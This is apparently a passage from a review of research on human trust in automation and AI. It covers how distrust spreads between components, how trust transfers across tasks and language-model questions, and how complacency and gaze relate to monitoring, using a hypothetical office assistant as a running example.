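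One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who responds to a false alarm immediately sees that nothing is wrong, but she discovers a miss only if she happens to look at the gauge. If the office assistant wrongly holds back a genuine invoice, the supplier will probably complain within days, whereas a forged invoice it pays may go unnoticed for months. The manager's trust in the assistant's other functions might therefore fall further after it holds back the genuine invoice, even though that mistake costs less.

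Jackson (2026) also found system-wide trust in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. Low reliability in one drone made them trust and use the other less, even though the other was perfectly reliable. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had only read about a failure.

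Lopez and colleagues report that system-wide trust has led to slower responses, worse performance and more checking of reliable components. In a 2011 flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller, participants' performance with every subsystem got worse, regardless of how reliable it was.

But agreement with an aid measures reliance, and people might rely on all the aids equally without trusting them equally. An operator with eight gauges may know that only the first gauge's aid is faulty and still follow one rule for all eight because that is easier than switching rules at every alarm. Trust ratings for each aid would help show whether operators trust the aids equally or only rely on them equally, though a tired operator might give eight similar ratings to save effort.

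### Measuring spillover

The difference between component-specific and system-wide trust is a matter of degree, so it helps to have a number for it. Spillover can be defined as

spillover = (fall in trust in the unfailed component) / (fall in trust in the failed component)

Suppose a wrong payment reduces the manager's trust in payments from 80 to 40 and her trust in summaries from 90 to 80. The spillover is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if her trust in summaries had stayed the same and 1 if it had fallen by as much as her trust in payments. A negative value would mean her trust in summaries had risen.

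The ratio needs a comparison group, because trust can change even when nothing fails. In Jieun Lee's replication, average trust in a pump that responded exactly as requested rose from 77.5 on the first run to 81.7 on the fourth. A researcher should therefore subtract the change among people who used the system for just as long without seeing a failure.

The spillover ratio is also unreliable when trust in the failed component hardly falls. When the replication's pump had a randomly wrong display but responded correctly, average trust was 4.6 points lower in the display and 7.7 points lower in the response than with no faults. That gives a spillover of 1.65, which would suggest that people blamed the working function more than the broken one. When the response was randomly wrong and the display was accurate, trust in the response was 2 points higher than with no faults, so the ratio is meaningless.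 These differences are probably noise, since the ratings showed no significant effects.

### When a failure should lower trust in other components

Researchers often treat system-wide trust as a mistake, but how far distrust should spread depends on how likely the components are to share faults.

Suppose the office assistant also translates foreign letters. The manager has little experience with its translations or summaries. She thinks each function has an 80 percent chance of being good (right 99 percent of the time) and a 20 percent chance of being poor (right 90 percent of the time), so she expects each to be right 97.2 percent of the time. Then she finds a wrong translation. A poor function is ten times as likely as a good one to make an error, so the probability that the translation function is poor rises to 71 percent, and its expected reliability falls to 92.6 percent.

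If the same model determines the quality of both functions, so that they are either both good or both poor, she should lower her estimate for summaries by the same amount. If their qualities are unrelated, she shouldn't lower it at all. When she isn't sure which is true and gives probability *r* to the shared model,

fall for summaries = *r* × fall for translations

If trust tracks expected reliability, the rational spillover equals *r*. At *r* = 0.5, the expected reliability of summaries falls to 94.9 percent, still above the 93.75 percent needed for unchecked use. If *r* is more than about 0.75, it falls below that level, and she should start checking summaries because of an error in a translation.

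A shared maker usually justifies a smaller *r* than a shared sensor, because a careless company may do careless work on all its products, but a broken sensor gives the same wrong reading to every function that uses it. A shared language model is in between, because two functions can depend on the same model while one also depends on a separate program, such as one that matches account numbers.

A long error-free record for summaries should also reduce the spillover, because it is direct evidence about them. The participants with eight gauges therefore had less reason to let their distrust spread, since they could watch seven of the aids make no errors. Still, a participant who suspected that all eight aids ran the same software had some reason to be wary of the other seven. Whether the spread was irrational depends partly on what people believed about how the aids worked, and on how many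 trials they had seen. Muir and Moray's operators seem fairly reasonable by this standard, because their distrust spread within one pump but not to an independent component.

System-wide trust can be useful. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works, where an operator should perhaps stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable.

### Giving each component its own voice

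Making components easier to tell apart by sight didn't lead people to trust each one separately in a 2018 study by Kluck and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues describe. Half the participants worked with four similar-looking drones and half with drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups showed system-wide trust.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house, either by moving sliders or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had a single assistant that controlled all four rooms, and the rest had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked in the first 12 trials, but in the next 48 the living-room lights worked only 60 percent of the time. The assistant announced each success or failure. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100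 after the first 12 trials and again at the end.

| Average trust in | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failed) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, but with one voice it also changed in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice may have promoted system-wide trust, while four voices may have promoted component-specific trust.

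However, trust in the other rooms went up in the one-voice group, where the average spillover was −0.74. It fell slightly in the four-voice group, where the average was 0.15, but the falls were not statistically significant. System-wide trust normally means that one failure lowers trust in everything else, and neither group clearly showed that. The one-voice group seems to have judged the working rooms by contrast with the broken one. Lopez and colleagues mention a study by Ross (2008) in which a reliable subsystem also seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one.

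The one-voice group's trust was arguably more accurate by the end. It rated the three rooms that never failed 65 on average, compared with 42 in the four-voice group, and the gap between its ratings of working and failing lights was 44 points instead of 18. Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were simply calibrating their trust to the reliable rooms. They prefer the explanation that trust was system-wide, because ratings of the other rooms changed while those rooms' reliability stayed the same. But a person who has seen 60 correct results instead of 12 has a good reason to raise her rating, even if the lights are no more reliable than before.

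Experience alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because both saw the same number of trials. Perhaps an assistant that admits its failures in the living room becomes more believable when it reports success in the kitchen, but only if the same voice gives both reports. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no group whose lights all kept working, and no group whose assistant failed without admitting it.

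After the failures began, the students used the automation less in the living room and more elsewhere, but the number of voices had no significant effect on this pattern. Giving an office assistant a separate voice or name for payments might therefore change the manager's questionnaire answers without changing which payments she checks. It might also mislead her about *r*, since four voices can come from one model.

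### Why factories and gauges gave different results

A 2020 review by Lopez and Pak, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, points to features of the experiments. As Lopez and colleagues summarise it, studies that found system-wide trust tended to give participants little freedom over how to use the automation. Many imposed time limits, a hard main task or a second task, and a person who can't keep up without help may not be able to decide separately how to use each aid. In the lighting experiment, by contrast, students worked at their own pace, were very confident that they could do the job by hand, and left most of the lights to the automation less than half the time.

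Most studies also recruited undergraduates with little experience of the system. Lopez and colleagues identified only three that ran over several days: the two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Practice may therefore teach people to tell components apart, but these studies also differed from the others in other ways, so the result can't be attributed to practice alone. For example, the components of a pasteurisation plant do different jobs, while the aids in a row of gauges all do the same job.

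The office manager is better placed than most of these participants to judge each function separately. She uses the assistant for months, usually without time pressure, and its functions do different jobs. But if the review is right about time pressure, her trust may become more system-wide at the end of the month, when all the invoices arrive together.

None of these experiments used a language model, and the results don't transfer easily. Operators in the plant could see that the pump and the valve were separate components. The assistant's summaries and payments may share a model, a voice and a text box, so a user may think of them as two functions of one component. If so, Muir and Moray's result suggests that distrust will spread from one to the other. A direct test could give people an assistant with both functions, make one function fail for some participants, and compare their trust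 in the other function with that of participants who saw no failures. The experimenters could also tell half the participants that one model does both jobs and the other half that each job has its own program. Spillover should be larger in the first half if it is a reasonable inference about shared faults, but similar in both if it comes from the effort of keeping track of several components.

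## Experiments on inferring one ability from another

Suppose the office assistant gains a new function that drafts replies to customers. The manager has no record of its replies, so she will first guess their quality from the summaries and payments she has already seen. Researchers call this trust transfer. It includes spillover after a failure, but trust gained from successes also transfers.

### A household robot and a simulated car

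Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested 32 people in two settings. In one, a research robot called Fetch picked up objects such as a soda bottle or a lemon, and drove around a laboratory furnished like a studio flat. In the other, participants sat in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, simulated in virtual reality, which parked or handled junctions, lane merges and roundabouts.

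Each setting had 12 tasks in two categories, and participants first sorted the tasks in each category into easy and hard ones. For three of the tasks, they then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I trust that the robot can perform the task successfully." Next they watched the robot attempt two other tasks from a single group, such as easy navigation. The researchers had programmed it either to succeed at both or to fail at both. Participants rated their trust in the robot on those two tasks, then rated the original three again. One of the three matched the demonstration in category and difficulty, one differed in difficulty, and one differed in category.

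Similarity between tasks strongly affected how much trust carried over. After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by an average of 0.28 points if both were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they weren't. In both settings, ratings also changed more within a category than across categories. They still changed somewhat across categories. For example, people trusted a robot slightly less to navigate after it dropped a lemon.

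Soh and colleagues also conclude that trust transfers more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy tasks to hard ones. After successful driving demonstrations, trust in easier tasks differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for harder tasks. For the household robot, the paper reports 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts this conclusion, so the two numbers were probably swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more easily to harder tasks, but that result was weak.

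The distance between two ratings is an imperfect measure of transfer, though. Suppose a participant initially rates her trust at 6 for an easy task and 3 for a hard one. If she sees the easy task succeed, her ratings might rise to 7 and 5, a distance of 2. If she sees the hard task succeed, they might rise to 7 and 6, a distance of 1. By distance, trust transferred better to the easy task, even though the hard task gained 2 points when unseen and the easy task gained only 1. Some of the reported asymmetry may therefore reflect what people believed before the demonstration.

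Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstration, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other category. A "general" score collected after a demonstration seems to measure mostly trust in what the person has just watched. Participants had nothing to lose if the robot failed, and the definition of trust used for automation requires something to be at stake, so the ratings are closer to opinions about competence.

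### Bayesian, neural and hybrid models of trust transfer

Earlier models represented a person's trust in a whole robot as a single value that rose after successes and fell after failures. Soh and colleagues replaced this value with a function that gives each task its own level of trust, from 0 to 1, and built three versions of it.

The Bayesian version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. It starts from the wording of each task. Standard word vectors, which are lists of 50 numbers that place words with similar uses close together, turn a description such as "pick and place a lemon" into a point. The model then learns to project these points into a space with three dimensions, where tasks that people treat alike should lie close together. If *D* is the distance between two tasks in that space, their similarity is

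*k* = exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup>)

Every task has a hidden score, and a higher score means more trust. When the robot succeeds at one task, Bayes' rule raises that task's score. After a first demonstration, the score of each other task rises by a fraction *k* of that increase. This fraction is 78 percent for a task at distance 0.5, 37 percent at distance 1, and about 2 percent at distance 2. Failures lower the scores in the same way. A final step converts each score to a trust level between 0 and 1.

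Since *k* is the same in both directions, similarity alone can't explain why hard and easy tasks behave differently. Soh and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives tasks different starting scores, calculated from their descriptions. The other, which worked better, adds imaginary past successes and failures to represent the average participant's earlier experience.

The neural version replaces Bayes' rule with a recurrent network, a kind of neural network that keeps a memory. The network stores the robot's history as a list of numbers called the trust vector. After each demonstration, learned "gates" control how much of the old memory the network overwrites. A second network turns the task's description into a vector of the same length. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The model can learn update rules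 that no rational observer would follow, which is an advantage if people don't follow Bayes' rule either, but its memory is hard to interpret.

The hybrid keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network. In some updates the correction was large while the Bayesian part was close to zero. But removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, perhaps because there was so little training data.

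To test the models on unseen tasks, the researchers removed all ratings of one task, trained on the other 11, and predicted the missing ratings. They repeated this for each task. The table gives the average error on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One changing trust value for the whole robot | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Bayesian, no allowance for difficulty | 0.174 | 0.207 |
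| Bayesian, with imaginary past experience | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid's errors were 20 percent smaller than those of the single-value model for household tasks and 27 percent smaller for driving. The gain is real but not huge, since an error of 0.16 is still about one point on the seven-point rating scale. The "unseen" tasks were also similar to tasks the model had trained on. For example, when the researchers held out the lemon, the model had still trained on ratings for the apple.

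The model's only information about a task comes from the words that describe it. For a robot that had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, it predicted plausible trust values of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but also an implausible 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

### Capability and intention

A person may trust a robot to succeed at what it attempts without trusting it to attempt the right thing. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) uses "intention" to mean what the robot is trying to achieve, including how much risk it accepts. Similarly, an office payments function might always pay the right amount but pay on the day the invoice arrives, although the firm would rather keep its cash until the due date.

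Xie and colleagues recruited 400 people for an online game about a drone. Software chose where the drone went, but half of the participants believed a robot was choosing and half believed another player was. In each round, participants could let the other party choose or give up 3 points to take over. In the first task, the drone searched for targets in good or bad weather. The capable drone succeeded every time in clear weather and 66 percent of the time in thunderstorms, while the less capable one succeeded 66 percent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The software sent some drones after the larger number of targets despite the risk and chose the safer option for others.

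After five rounds of searching, participants moved on to mapping and fire-fighting, where they no longer saw results. Mapping needed the same ability to take photographs in bad weather but involved no choice about risk. Fire-fighting needed a different ability but involved the same choice about risk. If people keep separate beliefs about capability and intention, their beliefs about capability should carry over mainly to mapping and their beliefs about intention mainly to fire-fighting.

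The results in the robot group roughly fit the hypothesis. A smaller shift in ratings between two tasks means more transfer. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of capability shifted by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Ratings of intention shifted by 0.22 and 0.16 for the same pairs. The paper words the comparison for intention backwards, but its numbers fit the hypothesis. The differences are statistically significant but small, especially for capability.

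Intention had a clearer effect on decisions to delegate. Participants who favoured the riskier option were more willing to delegate to a robot they saw as a risk-taker, and those who favoured the safer option were less willing. A model that included capability, intention and the participant's own preference alongside self-reported trust predicted the decisions clearly better than self-reported trust alone. Participants who thought they were working with a human reported more trust but didn't delegate significantly more often.

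The game also showed a problem with judging a function by its record. At the end, participants guessed which of the four types of drone they had worked with. Among those who had worked with the less capable, cautious type and believed that another player was in charge, 52.5 percent thought it was the capable, cautious type, and only 25 percent guessed correctly. A cautious agent avoids the cases that would reveal its limits. If the office assistant passed every difficult invoice back to the manager, the manager could learn little from its clean record about how it would handle those invoices.

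### The human generalization function

A language model has far more abilities for people to guess at than a drone does. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the belief a person has, after seeing model *f*'s answer to question *x*′, that *f* will answer another question *x* correctly.

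To estimate it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for a revised estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions and covered subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. Respondents did not know which model they were judging.

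For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, tells them nothing about its arithmetic. Random sampling would therefore have wasted most of the survey. After each of seven stages, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's questions from the tenth it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

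They then tested whether the changes were predictable, using 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT would rank them correctly about 81 percent of the time. A baseline based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60 percent, and GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt, scored 64 percent. People's generalizations therefore follow a pattern that software can learn from the text of the questions. Errors also had more influence than successes, with BERT predicting an average 46 percent chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

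A better model might do worse in people's hands if its successes lead them to trust it with questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which a person would expect to be easier. A user gives the first model only arithmetic but, after seeing the second do multivariable calculus, gives it all three kinds of question. With one question of each kind, the user gains *G* from the first model and 2*G* − *L* from the second, where *G* is the value of a correct answer and *L* is the loss from an error. The second model can do strictly more, but it is worth less to this user whenever *L* is greater than *G*.

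To look for the effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the belief, each question scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The score rises with confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong, and α sets how much the doubt counts. Because α corresponds to *L*/*G*, the matching threshold for unchecked use, *L*/(*L* + *G*), is α/(1 + α). The researchers divided each model's total by the highest score possible for that model. The table shows four of the eight models, all from 2023 or earlier.

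| Model | Threshold 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when a wrong answer lowered the score as much as a correct answer raised it, and worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

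That conclusion is probably too strong for this evidence. The arithmetic example shows that a better model can do more harm, but the scores don't show that GPT-4 did. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. The table implies that they were a little over 60 percent confident about GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61 percent confident about Alpaca's, a difference of a point or two. Someone who required 99 percent confidence wouldn't rely on either model if they were only 62 percent confident. Dividing by each model's own maximum also removes the effect of GPT-4 making fewer errors. In addition, BERT estimated the beliefs, and each score used only 500 pairs of questions.

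The specific failures are more convincing. Llama-2 solved a problem about saving and spending but got a simple sum wrong. It tracked one player through position swaps in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player. In a small side study of chemistry and logic questions, people also predicted other people's answers better than a language model's.

All these models are now obsolete, and newer ones would surely get many of the same questions right. But models' abilities are still uneven. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success at predicting some facts in a dataset often did not carry over to another fact in the same dataset. The model's ratings of its own skill were a comparatively unreliable guide. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define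 a concept such as metaphor but fail to recognise examples of it, which a person who understood the definition would find easy. The failures have probably moved to harder or stranger questions, where users have even less idea what to expect.

### Do mistakes on easy tasks count for more?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people wrongly apply to AI reasoning that is reasonable for humans, such as doubting that someone who fails an easy sum can do a hard one. They call this human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. Its errors had no relation to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also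 lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

Projection leads people to judge an AI system by a single level of ability. If it beats people at hard problems, they assume it also beats them at easy ones, so they use it for everything or nothing. In a second experiment, people were right 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones, while the AI was right 66 percent of the time on both. The best policy was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard set, which gave an expected success rate of 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for giving the AI both sets. Even after 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34 percent of participants gave the AI both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

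An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates the earlier findings. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

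Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, but the difference wasn't significant. Easy errors did lower survey ratings of how useful people expected AI to be. Projection may therefore affect what people say about a tool more than what they will pay for it. The bids may also have differed little because Anthis and colleagues ordered the diagrams by difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to spot. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

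The bids also varied fairly little with the error rate. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the tool to succeed 90 percent of the time should have bid 45 cents, and someone who expected 50 percent should have bid 25. The actual bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.

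### Comparing predicted trust with measured reliability

Researchers can use these studies to estimate how much a person will trust a function they haven't used yet. Comparing that estimate with the function's measured reliability shows whether the person is likely to trust it too much or too little.

The table below shows what a model of trust transfer predicts the manager will believe about four functions after seeing only a few good summaries. All the numbers are invented. Replies and translations have the same costs as summaries, and checks catch 80 percent of errors.

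| Function | Predicted belief | Measured reliability | What she would do | What she should do | Loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.97 | 0.95 | Rely unchecked | Rely unchecked | 0 |
| Replies | 0.70 | 0.90 | Check | Check | 0 |
| Translations | 0.96 | 0.90 | Rely unchecked | Check | 0.12 |
| Payments | 0.98 | 0.9985 | Leave off | Check | 0.50 |

She needs a warning about translations, and the assistant could require a check by default. For payments, she needs some evidence that the function is better than she thinks. A gap between her belief and a function's reliability matters only when a trust threshold lies between the two. The gap is smallest for payments, where it does the most harm, and largest for replies, where it does none because both values are in the range that requires checking.

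*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people using AI agents for the first time. They had few clear cues beforehand, so they learned what an agent could do from its results. A manager who finds out this way that a system translates badly will already have sent some bad translations, so a warning has to come before then to be useful.

To make the comparison, researchers have to record beliefs as probabilities, as Vafa and colleagues did, or infer them from bids. Predicting beliefs precisely enough is harder. The best of Soh and colleagues' models was off by about 0.16 on average, while the range in which payments are worth using with checks runs only from 0.9960 to 0.99975. Predictions this rough could flag a function that people expect to work but that fails a third of the time. They are not precise enough to show whether a manager will trust payments slightly too much, so the firm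 would do better to require checks on payments whatever she believes.

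## Experiments on how well people monitor automation

Requiring the manager to approve every payment protects the firm only if she notices the wrong ones. The share of wrong payments she notices is the detection rate, *d*, from the earlier calculations. It depends largely on her attention, which tends to drift away from a machine that usually works. Psychologists call it complacency when people watch automation less than they should because they assume it is working.

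### Missed faults in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a marker on a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

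The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed at 87.5 percent for some participants (14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block) and at 56.25 percent for others (9 of 16). For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability varied, compared with about 33 percent when it was constant. This difference emerged after only about 20 minutes.

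The routine missed an average of about 28 malfunctions in every 100 in both conditions. Participants missed roughly 19 of those 28 when the routine's reliability was constant and 5 when it varied. The combined performance of the person and the routine therefore depended heavily on whether its reliability was constant.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and people could stay alert for half an hour. They missed failures when they also had other work to do. The office manager approves payments between other jobs, and so is at risk of missing failures too.

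The effect of reliability by itself is less clear. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand. All these routines failed far more often than a usable payments function would. Even the better routine in the flight simulator missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. A payments function that errs once in 1,000 payments would give the manager about one error a year to practise on, so she might catch far fewer than 33 percent of errors.

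If a firm planted errors at irregular intervals to measure *d*, they would also give the manager a reason to keep checking its payments function. No firm would make the function itself less steady to keep her alert. The flight experiment makes this benefit of planted errors plausible but doesn't test it, because its participants faced real failures of the routine.

Complacency overlaps with automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice without weighing other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that attention is central to both. The review attributes them to a combination of characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation, so it is hard to treat complacency as simply a character flaw.

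### Whether people looked too little

Moray and Inagaki pointed out that even the best schedule for checking instruments leaves gaps, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Suppose a faulty gauge stays visible for 10 seconds. An operator who glances at it every 12 seconds will catch about 83 percent of faults, and one who glances every 30 seconds will catch about 33 percent. But glancing every 30 seconds may be the right choice if steering needs almost constant attention and a missed fault would do little harm.

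The 1993 experiment partly answers this objection. Failures were equally common on average in both conditions, so their number can't explain why one group caught so many more. However, participants whose routine kept changing in reliability had more to learn from each glance, because it might show that a bad period had begun. Some extra looking would have been sensible, though it isn't obvious how much. The detection rates alone also can't show how often participants looked.

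Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) addressed this by repeating the flight task with an eye tracker. People again missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and high, and they looked at its gauges less often. In related work, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people were less likely to become complacent when they were told how the automation's reliability depended on the circumstances.

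This supports the idea that people missed failures because they looked too little and not, say, because they reacted slowly. It doesn't quite settle the argument with Moray and Inagaki, because the best schedule also calls for fewer glances at automation that seldom fails. To show that people looked less than they should have, a researcher has to assign values to a glance and a missed failure, and a laboratory task has no natural values for them. The benefit of an explanation also suggests that some of what looked like complacency was functional ambiguity. If people watch better once they know when the automation tends to fail, part of the problem was that they didn't know when to look.

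For the office assistant, the comparison is possible in principle. Under the costs assumed earlier, if the summaries function goes wrong about once in 1,000 summaries, the manager should keep checking about one summary in six. By this standard, she is complacent if she checks one in 20, even if she has caught every error so far, but not if she checks one in three and has just missed an error.

### Gaze and checking frequency as measures of trust

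People who trust a function have less reason to watch it, so how much they watch it may indicate how much they trust it. Muir and Moray found that plant operators watched automation more closely when they distrusted it. Researchers can record gaze continuously without interrupting anyone, whereas they usually have to wait for a break to give a questionnaire. If each function has its own display, gaze can also provide a separate measure for each one.

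Looking away from an automated system is a sign of reliance, which is distinct from trust, so researchers have to compare gaze with the trust people report. Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, a driving-simulator study of 35 people. The car drove itself while the participants did a separate visual task. Those who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less often, and people whose trust rose during the session also monitored it less as the session went on. Hergeth and colleagues suggest that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour, and that researchers might eventually infer a driver's trust from gaze alone. Changes within each person are more useful for that purpose than differences between people, because some drivers look around more than others however much they trust the car.

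Whether a glance counts as monitoring depends on what the person looks at. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* describes a simulator study of 34 people in a car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. When trust was higher, drivers looked more at displays inside the car, especially a tablet, and looked at them sooner. The study suggests that very high trust may draw attention away from the displays that matter for monitoring. A researcher who counted every glance at a screen as monitoring would therefore wrongly conclude that higher trust goes with more monitoring.

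People can also divide their gaze equally among functions that need different amounts of monitoring. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They split their attention about equally among the three throughout the experiment, and their ability to detect failures was similar across the displays. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they had more work.

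The study concludes that people who monitor several displays default to system-wide trust. That fits the experiments with gauges but has the same weakness, because behaving the same way towards each display doesn't prove that people trust them all equally. The worst display went wrong six times as often as the best, and participants may have known this but still looked from one display to the next out of habit.

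People can also look straight at a mistake without recognizing it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* studied this problem using a simulated convoy of three vehicles, with an intelligent agent that helped plan the route. Participants sometimes accepted bad recommendations, and the researchers used eye movements to investigate why. Participants who never looked at the relevant information were probably complacent, while those who read it and still accepted the bad route had probably misunderstood it. Better attention would help only the complacent participants.

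Gaze would be a poor measure of the manager's trust in each of the office assistant's functions, because summaries and payments appear in the same text box. The firm could more easily count how often she opens the original message behind a summary and how often she opens the invoice before approving a payment. She should check payments more often even if she trusts both functions equally, because a wrong payment does far more harm than a wrong summary. The raw frequencies therefore don't show which function she trusts more. A change in either frequency over time is more informative if the stakes and her workload have stayed the same.

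### Pilots' attention in DARPA's dogfights

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to infer trust from pilots' attention in military jets. It set up the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to increase pilots' trust in software that flies a fighter aircraft in close combat. *ACE*, DARPA's description of the programme, also lists measuring, calibrating and predicting that trust among its aims. The plan divides the work by function. A human may develop the strategy and choose targets and weapons, while the software handles the details of manoeuvring.

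A pilot who doesn't trust the software to manoeuvre will keep looking up from managing the wider battle to see what the aircraft is doing, and researchers can measure this. *Automating Flight Control* (Leonida, 2021) reports that test pilots at the University of Iowa flew in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded where their heads and eyes pointed. DARPA hoped to learn how much the pilots checked on the software from how often they looked out of the window instead of working on their battle-management task. It also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance a vehicle covers between human takeovers.

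The software generated control inputs for the L-29, and a safety pilot carried them out. The participants felt the acceleration of a real jet, which a simulator can't reproduce. But if they kept in mind that a person was always at the controls, some of the trust the sensors measured may have been trust in the safety pilot.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied nine pilots in live-flight combat scenarios. They combined three indicators: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They report validating these measures against conventional trust ratings. However, the sample was small, and all the participants were evaluation pilots, whose job is to judge aircraft.

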